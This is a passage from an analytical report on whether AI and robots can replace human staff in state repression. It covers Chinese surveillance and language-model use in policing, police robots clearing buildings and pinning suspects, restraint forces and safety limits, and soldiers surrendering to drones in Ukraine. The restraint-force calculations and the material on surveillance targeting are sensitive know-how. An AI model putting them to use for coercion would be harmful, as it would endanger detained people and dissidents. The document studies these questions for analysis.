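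Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, gives one reason rulers want surveillance technology. A dictator who cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by spending on welfare. If he can identify the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that the Chinese police introduced in different counties at different times. Counties with a completed system spent more on public security and arrested more political activists than counties that did not yet have one, but spent less on welfare and other public goods. Counties that expected trouble might have adopted the system sooner, but the results held when Xu adjusted for this in several ways. The higher security spending suggests that surveillance did not mainly save police labour, although some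 of the increase may have paid for equipment.

A ruler may also prefer machines because people resent them less than informants. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital and in-person surveillance both deterred civic participation, but digital surveillance did less harm to students' trust in other people and their view of the regime's legitimacy. Survey answers are weaker evidence than two decades of East German incomes, but they suggest that a ruler could avoid some of the damage the Stasi did.

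### AI in Chinese neighbourhoods

Chinese authorities are now adding AI to the grid system, which divides neighbourhoods into small units and assigns workers to watch over each one. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a Huawei patent for a neural network that pinpoints where a grid worker took a photograph. A research unit of the Jiangxi provincial government wants to predict incidents from data that grid workers upload. Both ideas rely on someone walking round the neighbourhood with a phone or terminal. A patent and a plan are poor evidence of what the system can do now.

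Language models have begun to take over some of the office work. Police in China are exploring the Chinese model DeepSeek for surveillance, data analysis and writing reports, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements to argue that the Chinese Communist Party uses language models to suppress dissent before it spreads.

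The state-run China Daily's *AI empowers smarter governance, safer communities* (2025) reports that a local version of DeepSeek gives legal advice and helps settle disputes between residents in a subdistrict of Qingdao. People who bring a dispute to such a service also tell the authorities who is angry with whom, which the authorities might otherwise have needed an informant to find out.

Global Times, another state outlet, reports in *Humanoid robots and DeepSeek AI employees deployed in Shenzhen* (2025) that one district of Shenzhen has a humanoid robot serving as a grid worker and police officer. But a robot on the pavement is conspicuous, and residents are unlikely to tell it in confidence what their neighbours think.

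### Fewer informants or more people checking leads?

Some people expect AI to largely replace informants, because people now arrange meetings by message, pay electronically and carry phones that record where they are. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) lends this some support with a game-theoretic model suggesting that the state may gain overall from technology even though its opponents can use it too. On this view, a state would need only a few analysts and a force to make targeted arrests.

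Sceptics reply that AI produces more leads than officers can check, and that serious opponents move offline. If so, the state would still need informants to report on the most important conversations, and more officials to visit homes.

| Staff | If AI replaces informants | If AI produces too many leads |
|---|---|---|
| Translators and listeners | far fewer | far fewer |
| Informants | far fewer | about as many |
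| Officials who check leads | fewer as models improve | more as data grow |
| People who arrest and guard | fewer, with better-chosen targets | more |

The sceptics are right that saving listeners' time may not reduce total staff. If a model passes on one in 1,000 of the three million calls and each lead takes two hours to check, the checks need 750 people a day. That is 94 percent fewer than the 12,500 needed to listen to every call. But without the model, the army would hardly have employed 12,500 listeners and would have left most of the calls unheard. Compared with that, the model creates work for 750 people. A better model that passed on one call in 10,000 would reduce this to 75, unless the army used the time saved to watch more people.

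Moving offline probably protects opponents less than the sceptics assume, at least where nearly everyone carries a phone, because giving up a phone attracts attention. Going offline is safer if many people do it at once, or if a movement needs little coordination. The marchers in Leipzig could gather without mobile phones because they knew that the demonstrations took place on Mondays.

A state also needs fewer people to check leads if it is willing to arrest more of the wrong people. Several intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that a vague suspicion is often enough for Israel to place Palestinians in administrative detention, which allows it to hold them without charge or trial for renewable six-month terms. A state that detains people this readily can leave leads unchecked, but it needs more soldiers and guards to arrest and hold them.

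So far, the sceptics have been closer to the truth about staffing. In Xinjiang and the West Bank, more data went together with more visits or arrests. But both cases predate the strongest language models, and neither government seems to have been trying to save staff. A government that wanted to save staff could skip some of the visits. In Xinjiang, a program could have phoned the missing villager and asked him, as the officials did, whether he had been working in the fields. The system had lost track of him, which was why officials visited, so the program could not have checked his answer against his phone's location. Somebody would have had to go and look, or ask a neighbour.

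## Entering and searching a building

Officials who need to inspect something in person often have to enter a building. They approach it, get through the door, look into each room and deal with anyone inside. They may then search for hidden things and take away or preserve what they find.

The word "search" covers two different jobs. One is checking that no armed person is inside, which police and soldiers call clearing. The other is looking through a home for objects or information, such as a pistol, a list of names or a phone. To clear a flat, officers look into every space big enough to hold a person, and there may be only 20 of those. A search for objects can involve hundreds of drawers, boxes and pockets, because something as small as a memory card fits inside a sock. Police and armies now regularly send machines in first to help with clearing, but they still seem to do nearly all searches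 for objects and information by hand.

### Getting through the door

A machine doesn't have to open the door if people make an opening for it. In Houston in August 2026, police broke an apartment window and flew a drone inside to end a standoff with a man accused of holding his girlfriend captive, according to ABC13 Houston's *SWAT officers fly drone into N. Houston apartment to arrest man* (2026). In an older case described by the American College of Emergency Physicians (2021), officers broke down the front door with a ram mounted on an armoured vehicle, then a small tracked robot drove in. These methods work even when the door is locked, but they do damage and warn everyone inside.

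Some robots can now open ordinary doors by themselves. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid robot called Alex, with partial funding from the US Navy's research office. Alex finds the handle and the door panel with two cameras in its head. If the panel of a closed door is set back inside the frame, Alex knows to push. It approached, opened and walked through a pull door in 45 seconds, compared with 106 seconds for a program written in 2021 for an earlier humanoid.

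The robot Alex opened a laboratory door in all 23 tests, but the researchers did not have it walk through every time because its walking was not reliable enough and a fall could have damaged it. In a separate run, a person on the other side pulled the door out of its hand four times and someone blocked the doorway once, but Alex still got through in 65 seconds. A resident leaning his full weight on the door would be a harder test.

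Unfamiliar doors cause more trouble. An expert needed almost two hours to adapt Alex's program to a break-room door with a stiffer handle, and the robot kept falling as it walked through. The robot in *Video2DoorTraversal* (2026) was trained on a simulated copy of one push door. In 85 of 105 attempts (81 percent), it got through three similar doors it had not been trained on. Doors that close themselves and open towards the robot are harder because it has to hold the door open while moving its arm and base together. *Diffusion Policy for Coordinated Control of a Nonholonomic Mobile Base* (2026) describes an earlier system that managed such doors but failed when the door was a colour missing from its training data. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), a robot had difficulty grasping handles on the right-hand side, probably because its training data included fewer of them.

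Schulze and colleagues tested a wheeled robot with an arm in two occupied buildings, a care home and a university office block. A 2026 dissertation with the same title as the Alex paper reports that the robot handled more than 88 percent of doors at both sites. It completed 88.6 percent of 79 errands at one site and 80 percent of 40 at the other. If a robot had an 88 percent chance of getting through each closed door, failures were independent and it could not retry, it would get through five in a row about 53 percent of the time.

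The owners of those doors wanted the robot to get through, but in a standoff someone may have locked the door or pushed a wardrobe against it. *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a review for US police by the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center, lists hard-to-open doors among the reasons a four-legged robot may be unable to search a whole building.

### Looking into each room

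Robots were exploring unknown spaces without constant steering well before 2026. In the 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, held in a Kentucky cavern by the US military research agency DARPA, one person supervised each team's robots. Each team had an hour to find 40 objects, including backpacks, phones and heated dummies representing survivors. The winning team found 23. This was a remarkable result in the dark with poor radio contact, but police could not declare a building clear after a search that missed so much.

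Police and soldiers mainly use four types of machine indoors. A throwable robot is a small wheeled camera that an officer tosses through a window. Tracked robots came from bomb disposal, and many have an arm. Four-legged robots, or robot dogs, walk over obstacles that stop tracked robots. Small drones can fly in through a window. The table lists typical abilities, which vary by model.

| Machine | Stairs | Closed doors | Clutter | Darkness | Lost signal |
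|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwable robot | no | no | easily gets stuck | infrared camera on some | usually stops |
| Tracked robot | climbs many | some, with an arm | debris can block the tracks | night vision on some | usually stops |
| Four-legged robot | yes | some, with an arm | steps over much of it but can slip | thermal camera on some | usually stops or waits |
| Small indoor drone | flies up | no, but some break windows | flies over it but can catch on things | thermal camera on some | some navigate alone |

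Nearly all police robots are teleoperated, at least for the difficult parts. According to the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center, a robot dog keeps its own balance and can step around small obstacles, but most police forces that own one steer it manually. Some can open a door with little help but need the operator to pick something up. The police in St Petersburg, Florida, paid $226,000 for a robot dog with an arm, extra cameras and a radio that extended its range.

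Manufacturers say their newer drones need less steering. The Israeli arms company Rafael combines drones with a robot dog, and Defense Update reports that the drones can fly for up to 15 minutes while mapping a building and avoiding obstacles. Company sources told Janes that the system could find enemy fighters where communications are unreliable. These are the maker's claims, and 15 minutes is a short time to search a building if all its doors are shut.

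#### Four uses of a robot dog in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025) describes every use of the department's robot dog between July 2024 and June 2025. There were only four, all by the SWAT team, which handles armed standoffs and other high-risk operations.

In September 2024 the robot checked an overgrown yard that a tracked robot would have had difficulty crossing. The team then used it to open the door of the house, and it went in. It passed along a narrow hallway but couldn't open the next door because of a fault in its gripper camera. A police dog and its handlers went in, and officers finished the search and found nobody there.

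In December the robot searched a cluttered apartment for a man wanted for an assault with a sword. Its thermal camera picked up possible body heat under a pile of belongings in a closet, and the man came out during the search. In February 2025 it watched a shed until a man came out with a pistol and ran away. Police caught him later. In March the robot checked a littered apartment building after officers had taken the suspect into custody, and the officers then completed the search themselves.

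The robot therefore changed what officers knew before they went in, and in one case helped to bring someone out. It did not remove the need for people to search. This makes sense even if a robot sees most of a building. Let p be the chance that someone is inside and c the chance that the robot would find him if he were. If the robot finds nobody, the chance that someone is there after all is:

p × (1 − c) / (1 − p × c)

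If p is 50 percent and c is 90 percent, this leaves about 9 percent. An officer would much rather enter at 9 percent than at 50, but he would still wear a ballistic vest and check behind the doors.

### When the robot finds someone

On 6 March 2024 a man in Barnstable, Massachusetts, fired a rifle at police and barricaded himself in a house. Massachusetts State Police's *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024) describes how state troopers deployed a robot dog and two tracked robots. An operator steered the robot dog through the two upper floors and found nobody. In the basement, the operator was about to use the robot dog to open a door when the man came out of a bedroom with the rifle.

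The man knocked the robot over and started up the stairs. The operator got it back on its feet and walked it up after him. He knocked it down again and shot it three times, then fired at one of the tracked robots outside and missed. The SWAT team put tear gas into the house, and he surrendered to officers soon after. CBS News reports that nobody was hurt.

Finding a suspect with a robot does not necessarily end a standoff, though some accounts treat the two as the same. In Barnstable the robot found the man and drew his fire, but he surrendered only after police used gas. The State Police describe no officer entering before he surrendered, so the robot may well have spared an officer a gunfight on the stairs. They say it removed the need to send people in "at that stage of response".

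Police can also use robots to talk to people or take a weapon away. In the case from the American College of Emergency Physicians, the man pointed a handgun at the tracked robot, and police used its loudspeaker to persuade him to walk out. In Sacramento in June 2026, a drone pilot found a wanted man with a large knife in a dark corner of a garage. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026), deputies taped a magnet to a drone and lifted the knife out of his grip. A robot dog cleared debris, and a police dog then caught him. This probably worked because he was barely conscious. An alert person could have held on to the knife or hit the drone with it.

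#### How failures show

The operator can usually see on his screen that something has gone wrong:

- The picture tips sideways when the robot falls or someone knocks it over. Many robot dogs can get up again.
- The picture goes dark, but the robot still responds to the controls, when someone has covered the camera. In a 2024 hotel standoff in Texas, a robot ended up under a sheet and had to get free of it, according to Becher (2025), in *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force*.
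- The picture and the controls both fail when the robot loses its radio link or someone destroys it. The operator may not know which. In Barnstable the troopers discovered the bullet damage only afterwards.

Drones are also fragile. A suspect in South Carolina destroyed a police drone during a long standoff (Officer.com, *Suspect Destroys S.C. Police Drone, Injures K-9 During Lengthy Standoff*, 2026). After such failures, the police at least know that the search is incomplete. But if the camera misses a man behind a curtain, the room looks empty on the screen, and the police may learn of the mistake only when they walk in.

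#### How often robots end standoffs

Police publish many accounts of robots in standoffs but hardly any figures on how often the robots end them. The *Review of the Los Angeles Police Department Special Weapons and Tactics Operations* (2026), by the city Police Commission's inspector general, describes the form officers fill in after each operation. Its examples of what can end an incident include tactics, negotiators and police dogs, but not robots.

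The SWAT team deployed 124 times in 2024, so four uses of the robot dog in an overlapping 12-month period equal about 3 percent of deployments. The team uses drones far more often. The LA Local (2026) reports 480 police drone flights for high-risk operations between June and December 2025, but some were presumably outdoors, and one standoff can involve several flights. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Detail 2025 Report* (2025) lists roughly 105 drone missions by 20 November, six of them for barricaded suspects. San Diego Police Department's *SDPD UAS Annual Report FY2026* (2026) records flights inside buildings, including one during a standoff in May 2026, but such entries give little information about why a suspect came out.

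Most suspects give up without a fight even without a robot. Between 2012 and 2022, the Los Angeles team resolved 92 percent of its incidents without using force. It had no robot dog in those years, though it may have used older robots. In one standoff that the inspector general's staff watched in April 2025, a woman with two knives came out after several minutes of negotiation. If a robot had been there, the police might have credited it with her surrender.

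#### Less danger but about as many officers

About 40 people took part in each of the Los Angeles standoffs that the inspector general's staff observed. They closed streets, negotiated, drove armoured vehicles and waited with rifles. If such an operation lasts three hours, it takes 120 staff hours. If a robot spares five officers half an hour inside, it saves two and a half hours but takes half an hour of an operator's time, so the net saving is two hours, or less than 2 percent.

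Counting minutes understates the robot's value, because going in first is the part of the job most likely to get an officer killed. It may also be the part officers are most reluctant to do, so a commander who could not find five volunteers to climb the stairs might still find one person willing to operate the robot from a van.

### Who enters first in Gaza

Israeli forces in Gaza have faced booby traps as well as gunmen, and have sent in several kinds of scout before soldiers. *Gaza becomes Israel's testing ground for military robots*, a Haaretz article reposted by Jews for Justice for Palestinians, quotes the chief executive of the robot company Robotican as saying that the aim is to enter first and identify traps and other hazards. The article describes drones that photograph rooms before soldiers go in. It also reports that the army's Vision 60 robot dog is heavy (51 kilograms), expensive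 ($150,000) and limited in radio range.

Soldiers can carry smaller machines more easily. Israel Hayom (2025) describes a 13-kilogram tracked robot from Roboteam that climbs stairs and has an arm for breaching doors. According to CTech, special units also use the Rooster, a drone in a metal cage that can roll along the floor where it has no room to hover. The army's dog unit has fitted dogs with small cameras. Modern War Institute's *The Dogs of Urban War* says these have helped handlers detect traps and fighters without exposing soldiers.

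The largest machines work from outside the building. JNS's *IDF deploys robotic APCs ahead of Gaza City offensive* (2025) reports that the army sent unmanned armoured vehicles to clear booby-trapped streets and buildings before ground troops entered. Israel Aerospace Industries says the army has carried out "fully robotic combat missions" with its technology, but according to Janes, the examples it gave were clearing paths, bridging and dealing with explosives, not searching houses.

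Israeli soldiers have also forced Palestinians to scout buildings, according to several Palestinians and Israeli soldiers who spoke to the Associated Press in 2025. Ayman Abu Hamadan says in the AP report, carried by The New Arab as *Israeli army's use of Palestinians as human shields in Gaza, West Bank*, that soldiers dressed him in army fatigues, fixed a camera to his forehead and sent him into houses to make sure they held no bombs or gunmen. In The Irish Times' *Israeli use of Palestinian human shields in Gaza is widespread, detainees say* (2025), another man says he had to search houses and inspect holes in the ground for 17 days, while soldiers stood behind him and entered once it was clear. Rights groups say Israel has done this in the West Bank too, for decades. The Israeli army says it prohibits the practice.

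A soldier's article in Haaretz, quoted by the pro-Palestinian advocacy group IMEU, put the number of captives used to check buildings at almost one per platoon. According to IMEU, he said the army had other ways to do this but using people was faster. This is one soldier's account, relayed by an advocacy group, but his explanation is plausible because a person can open an unfamiliar door, climb over rubble and look under a bed without a radio link or an operator. If the practice was as common as he says, robots had not become the usual way to clear a house, even in an army with many of them.

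### Searching a home for objects and information

Most home searches do not begin with a standoff, though police sometimes need a robot or a special team to get inside. The Los Angeles SWAT team reviews about 1,500 search and arrest warrants a year. In 2024 it took part in serving 14 high-risk warrants and only gave advice on most of the rest. The robot dog is a SWAT tool, so ordinary officers presumably carry out nearly all home searches without it.

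One of the high-risk warrants shows that clearing a building and searching it are different jobs. In August 2025 about 40 SWAT officers attended a briefing on a plan to arrest suspects in a shooting. At the hotel, negotiators called to a suspect through a bullhorn, and he came out. This made the room much easier to clear, but police still had to search the place, where they found a gun.

Sensors that detect people often miss objects. In Los Angeles, body heat may have revealed the man under the pile of belongings, but a pistol left there overnight would have been at room temperature. A metal detector would react to the bed frame as well as the pistol, so somebody has to take the pile apart.

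Searching a home requires most of the manual skills that robots still perform badly, and every object there is new to them. The searcher opens containers, lifts a mattress, runs a hand along the back of a shelf and feels the lining of a coat. He has to notice a loose panel without pulling down the wall. If he wants to leave the home usable, he also has to put everything back.

Suppose a flat contains 400 things to check. At 20 seconds each, an officer needs about 2.2 hours. On Playground's hardest robot tasks, each attempt by the leading language model took three minutes and cost $12 in model fees. At that rate, a robot would need 20 hours and $4,800 to search the flat. This estimate is probably too pessimistic because many of the checks would be easier than Playground's tasks, though it assumes that every attempt succeeds.

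Police also learn less from a partial search when they are looking for hidden items than when they are clearing a building. If they think there is a 50 percent chance that a flat contains a hidden document, and a robot could find it in only 30 percent of the likely places, an empty result lowers the chance to just 41 percent. That figure assumes the owner hid the document at random. Once people know what robots can't open or lift, they can hide things there, which would make an empty result even less informative.

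#### Judging what matters and keeping it

AI is more useful once somebody has found something. A language model can read photographed letters, translate them and compare names with a list, so officers who do not know the language do not have to seize every piece of paper. It could also guide the search by flagging items that need a closer look, such as a receipt for a storage locker. Much of the information that police once looked for in drawers is now on phones. Officers still have to find the phone and get it out of the house, but software can search a copy of its data far faster than a person could.

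They also have to record where each item was and who handled it, in case someone disputes the evidence. A robot's camera could help if the operator remembers to record. In the Los Angeles shed case the operator did not record the robot's view, but his own body camera was running. In Barnstable the damaged robot became part of the evidence, and police left it in the basement until specialists had documented the scene.

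#### Residents

While some officers search, others usually have to watch the people who live there. Someone may try to flush a document down the toilet, and a child may need medicine from a cupboard that the police have not yet checked. An officer can ask a frightened woman what is in a locked box and judge from her answer whether to break it open. A robot with a loudspeaker and a language model could hold the same conversation in her own language. But if her brother sits on the box and refuses to get up, somebody has to move him before the search can continue.

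## Arresting and restraining a person who resists

If the woman's brother stays on the locked box, officers may have to lift him off it, and if he hits out they may arrest him. An arrest usually takes minutes, while a house search takes hours, but the officers have to control a person who may be resisting. They also take custody of him, which means they physically control him and are responsible for his safety. By late 2026 machines had driven an armed man out of a motel room and pinned him to the ground, and had made soldiers lie down and surrender. In every account that records who took custody afterwards, it was people.

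### From the first order to the police car

An officer making an arrest gives an order, approaches the person, controls his arms and legs, handcuffs him, searches him and moves him to a car or cell. From the first touch until someone else takes over, the officer also has to keep the person alive. How hard each step is depends mostly on what the person does.

| Step | Compliant | Passively resisting | Actively resisting |
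|---|---|---|---|
| Order | obeys a loudspeaker | hears it and stays put | argues, attacks or runs |
| Close the distance | waits or walks over | waits | runs or shuts a door |
| Control the limbs | holds out his wrists | lets his arms hang or locks them | pulls, twists and strikes |
| Cuff | keeps still | someone has to position his arms | someone has to hold his arms still |
| Search | turns out his pockets | lies on some of them | may kick even when cuffed |
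| Move | walks | someone has to carry him | someone has to carry him as he struggles |
| Keep alive | says if he feels ill | may say nothing | may be short of breath from fighting |

A machine could plausibly do most of the tasks in the compliant column. It could tell a man to empty his pockets and walk to a vehicle, and use a camera to check that he did. But a person can stop complying at any point, often when he feels the handcuffs, and the machine then needs either the abilities in the last column or somebody nearby who has them.

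The main difficulty with passive resistance is lifting the person. An adult may weigh 80 kilograms, and humanoid robots built for factory work typically carry a few tens of kilograms at most. A limp body also bends at every joint, so its weight shifts as soon as someone raises it. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko report in *'Robots don't bleed'* that Ukrainian ground robots already evacuate wounded soldiers, and a stronger version might carry a protester. Unlike a wounded soldier, though, a protester doesn't want to be on the vehicle and can roll off it or link arms with the next person.

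However, a protester who is sitting still won't get away if a robot takes ten minutes to work out a safe grip, and most of the force the robot has to overcome is the protester's weight, which is predictable. Police may therefore have robots that can remove protesters from sit-ins, perhaps adapted from care robots, well before they have any that can arrest a person who fights.

### Holding someone without hurting him

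Suppose a robot has a man by the wrist and he jerks his arm away. The force on his wrist depends on how fast the arm moves (v), how long the robot takes to react (t) and how stiff its arm is (k, the extra force for each metre of stretch):

F = k × v × t

At 2 metres per second, this gives the following forces.

| Stiffness of the robot's arm | Reacts in 1 ms | Reacts in 10 ms | Reacts in 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
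| 1,000 N/m | 2 N | 20 N | 100 N |
| 5,000 N/m | 10 N | 100 N | 500 N |
| 20,000 N/m | 40 N | 400 N | 2,000 N |

The weight of the robot's own arm makes the jolt worse, and the formula leaves it out. But a fast controller with force sensors in the joints can react within milliseconds and keep the first jolt small.

When a man pulls his arm away from a robot arresting him, the robot must either give way or hold on. If it gives way, he frees his arm, but holding on requires the robot to pull as hard as he does, and the force on his wrist rises until one of them stops. Designers can make a factory robot yield to any unexpected contact. A robot making an arrest would have to resist some contacts and distinguish between a man who is trying to escape and one whose shoulder is about to dislocate.

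#### What the safety standards allow

Factories where people work beside robots have numerical limits for contact between the two. The International Organization for Standardization published these limits in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066 and included much of that document in its 2025 revision of the main industrial robot standard. There are separate limits for a brief knock, after which the body part can move away, and for sustained contact that traps it.

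| Body part | Sustained contact | Brief contact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | none allowed |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N |
| Upper arm | 150 N | 300 N |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N |

Gripping a wrist or pinning someone's back counts as sustained contact, so the lower figures apply. A robot that squeezes a wrist between two flat pads can resist a pull of at most 2 × μ × N, where N is the squeezing force and μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ at 0.5 and the squeeze at the 160 N limit, a man can free himself by pulling harder than 160 N, about the force needed to lift 16 kilograms. If sweat lowers μ to 0.3, he needs only 96 N. A hand or cuff that closes all the way round the wrist holds much better because his hand is too wide to slip through, but his pull then loads the bones and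 joints.

Officers routinely exceed these limits. Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *Applied Force During Prone Restraint*, measured how much weight 41 officers put on a person's back when they knelt on it as they were trained to. One knee transferred about 30 kilograms, or 300 N. Two knees transferred 23 kilograms plus about a quarter of the officer's weight. For a 90-kilogram officer, that is roughly 440 N, more than twice the limit for the back. The tests were staged, and officers in a real fight may well press harder. Mark Kroll has sat on the board of Axon, which makes stun devices and has an interest in how people explain deaths during arrests.

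A robot that exceeds the limits will not necessarily injure anyone, because the committee based many of them on the pressure at which pain begins, and healthy adults can usually withstand considerably more without injury. Police may lawfully cause some pain, so a standard for arrests would presumably allow more force. But no single figure would be right for everyone, since a hold that only hurts a young man may break the wrist of a woman of 80. The risk also depends on the direction of the force. A force of 200 N acting across an outstretched arm, 60 centimetres from the shoulder, puts a torque of 120 newton-metres on the joint, while the same force along the arm produces almost none.

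#### Breathing

A person pinned face down has to lift whatever is on his back each time he breathes in. If he has been fighting, he also needs far more air than usual. The US Justice Department told police in 1995 to get people off their stomachs as soon as they were handcuffed. Doctors still dispute how much the weight contributes to deaths. Healthy volunteers in laboratories have generally kept breathing adequately under weights, but they had not just run from the police, and most had no heart disease or drugs in their blood. An Associated Press investigation published in 2024 found that, over ten years, more than 1,000 people died after US police used force that is not meant to kill.

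Sensors might prevent some of these deaths. A robot could continuously measure the load on someone's back, time how long it had lasted and ease off at a set limit, without anger or fatigue. A robot that released pressure automatically would have been safer than the three officers who held George Floyd face down for more than nine minutes in Minneapolis in May 2020. They kept him pinned even after one of them asked whether to roll him onto his side and another could not find a pulse.

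If a machine automatically released anyone who went limp, people would soon learn to go limp to get free. An officer also can't be sure whether a limp man is pretending or in danger, but he can loosen his hold a little, talk to the man, feel whether he tenses up and call a colleague. He can also turn the man over and start resuscitation, a medical task that no police robot is equipped to do.

### How often people fight, and how well stun devices work

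Most arrests involve little or no fighting. *Injuries Associated with Police Use of Force* (Bozeman et al., 2018) covers two years of arrests by three mid-sized US police agencies. Officers made 114,064 arrests and used force in 893 incidents, or about one for every 128 arrests. The count presumably leaves out much minor force, such as tugging or steering someone by the elbow.

A robot that could arrest only compliant people might therefore handle the great majority of arrests. How much labour it saved would depend on how many officers had to stand by. Suppose an arrest normally takes two officers half an hour. If two officers wait nearby during every robot arrest in case the person fights, the robot saves no labour. If one pair covers four robots at once, it saves three quarters of the officers' time, but the pair may be several minutes away from a struggle that lasts thirty seconds.

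Police often train to restrain a struggling person as a team of up to five, with one officer for each limb and one to protect the head. With more officers, each can use less force, and a person whose arm is held still is less likely to injure it. Several robots could in theory do the same, but they would have to coordinate their grips on a moving body, and a mistake by one would put more force on the joints that another was holding.

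Stun devices are supposed to make such wrestling unnecessary. The best-known type, the Taser, fires two darts on wires and passes a current between them that makes the muscles contract, normally for five seconds. Both darts have to connect, far enough apart, and a thick coat can stop either one. *When Tasers Fail* (APM Reports, 2019) found that officers in some big US cities rated the devices as unreliable up to 40 percent of the time. It also counted 258 cases over three years in which a Taser failed to subdue someone and police then shot the person dead. Police forces define success differently, so their success rates are hard to compare, but they are well below what a robot working alone would need.

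Mounting the device on a robot would remove some causes of failure. The robot could aim steadily and wait for a clear shot, because a man with a knife is less of a danger to it than to an officer. It could not do much about a coat that blocks the shot, and a coat that stopped the first shot may well stop the second. Even if the failures were independent, a 40 percent failure rate per shot would leave 16 percent of people standing after two shots. When a shot works, somebody has five seconds to take hold of the person, who may have hit his head as he fell.

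Pepper spray, which a robot in Singapore carries, can likewise make someone stop fighting but cannot handcuff him.

### The robot that pinned a man in Lubbock

The closest thing to an arrest by a police robot took place on 18 September 2024 at a Days Inn in Lubbock, Texas. Swigonski relays the sheriff's office account in *Police Robot Defeats And Subdues Human In Historic Real Standoff*. Felix Delarosa, 39, had violated his parole by tampering with his electronic monitoring device, and he locked himself in his room when officers came for him. The officers heard a shot inside and called the sheriff's SWAT team. While negotiators tried to persuade him to come out, he fired several rounds at the team, and a sniper shot him as he looked through the window.

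Delarosa was wounded but still refused to surrender. According to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024), officers sent in a bomb-disposal robot because they knew he still had a weapon. Delarosa threw a sheet over the robot. TheBlaze's *High-tech hero* reports that he also shot at it. The robot then released tear gas into the room, and after several minutes he crawled out through the broken window.

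According to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*, a human operator controlled the robot as it shook off the sheet, released the gas and drove on top of Delarosa. The robot climbed onto his legs and body while he was on his hands and knees, according to JOE (2024). The SWAT team then ran in and seized him, about two hours after the standoff began. An ambulance took him to hospital with a gunshot wound and injuries from the robot. The Texas Rangers opened an investigation, and the deputy who had shot him went on paid leave.

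The robot spared officers a very dangerous approach to the window and kept Delarosa in place while they reached him. TheBlaze overstates the robot's role in saying that it "singlehandedly incapacitated" an armed man, since negotiators gave the orders, a sniper wounded him, an operator steered the robot, and officers took him into custody. By the time the robot touched him, he had been shot and could hardly see or breathe, so the incident is a poor test of whether it could hold a healthy man. Driving a heavy machine onto someone also puts the kind of pressure on the body that makes restraint dangerous.

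Police in the area had already used gas and robots together in 2021, when a gunman in nearby Levelland killed the Lubbock sheriff's SWAT commander and four other people were wounded. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quotes the sheriff as saying that robots entered the house and gas then drew the man out. He was injured by the time officers had him in custody. In both standoffs, the machines moved the arrest from a room the gunman controlled to open ground where officers were waiting.

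### Soldiers who surrendered to machines

There are many more examples of people surrendering to machines in Ukraine, and supporters of military robots cite them as a preview of what the machines will do. Most of the accounts come from Ukrainian units, officials and manufacturers, all of whom have reasons to publicize them.

The first well-documented case took place in the Kharkiv region, and Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced it on 9 July 2025. Flying drones and ground robots loaded with explosives hit a Russian position that had withstood two assaults by neighbouring units. As another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the survivors wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender and held it up. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* says aerial drones guided two men to Ukrainian lines, where the Ukrainians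 took them into custody. Hubina (2025), in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, gives the same account, based on the brigade's statement.

*A drone lab on the front lines*, a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a different account, in which a robot fires a rocket and broadcasts the message "Surrender or die", and seventeen Russians come out with their hands up. The number was more likely two, which is the figure in accounts that draw directly on the brigade and in CNN's later report, for which Kottasová and colleagues interviewed the unit's commander. The columnist may have mixed up two incidents. In the column, as in the other accounts, waiting Ukrainian soldiers take the men prisoner.

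The commander told CNN that his unit took the position "without a single shot being fired", though it did use explosives. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry stayed out of the fight and entered once the Russians had surrendered and the treeline was clear. President Volodymyr Zelensky celebrated the operation again in April 2026, which could be mistaken for news of a second one, but Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) identifies the event in his video as the one from July 2025. The Decoder, reporting on the same announcement, cautions that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous".

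In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot with a machine gun. A video released by the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, shows them walking up one at a time, taking off their gear and lying down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous but also says it works under remote supervision. The software finds and tracks targets, which is much less than deciding to accept a surrender. The Lowy Institute places the incident near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, and describes the vehicle as remotely piloted. Neither account identifies who collected the three men. Somebody presumably had to, because the robot could not search or tie them, and they could have stood up again if its gun had jammed.

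Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, counted more than 100 Russians who surrendered that winter after encountering drones. UNITED24 Media describes operators watching them from the air and guiding them to Ukrainian positions.

#### Operation Vivaldi

By far the largest group surrendered in September 2026, during Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the north of the Donetsk region. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes how the Ukrainians dropped armed robots from the air more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. They also used armoured personnel carriers packed with explosives. Ukraine says it captured over 250 Russians. CNN could not verify that figure, but Russian military bloggers complained publicly about supply shortages and command failures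 that led to surrenders.

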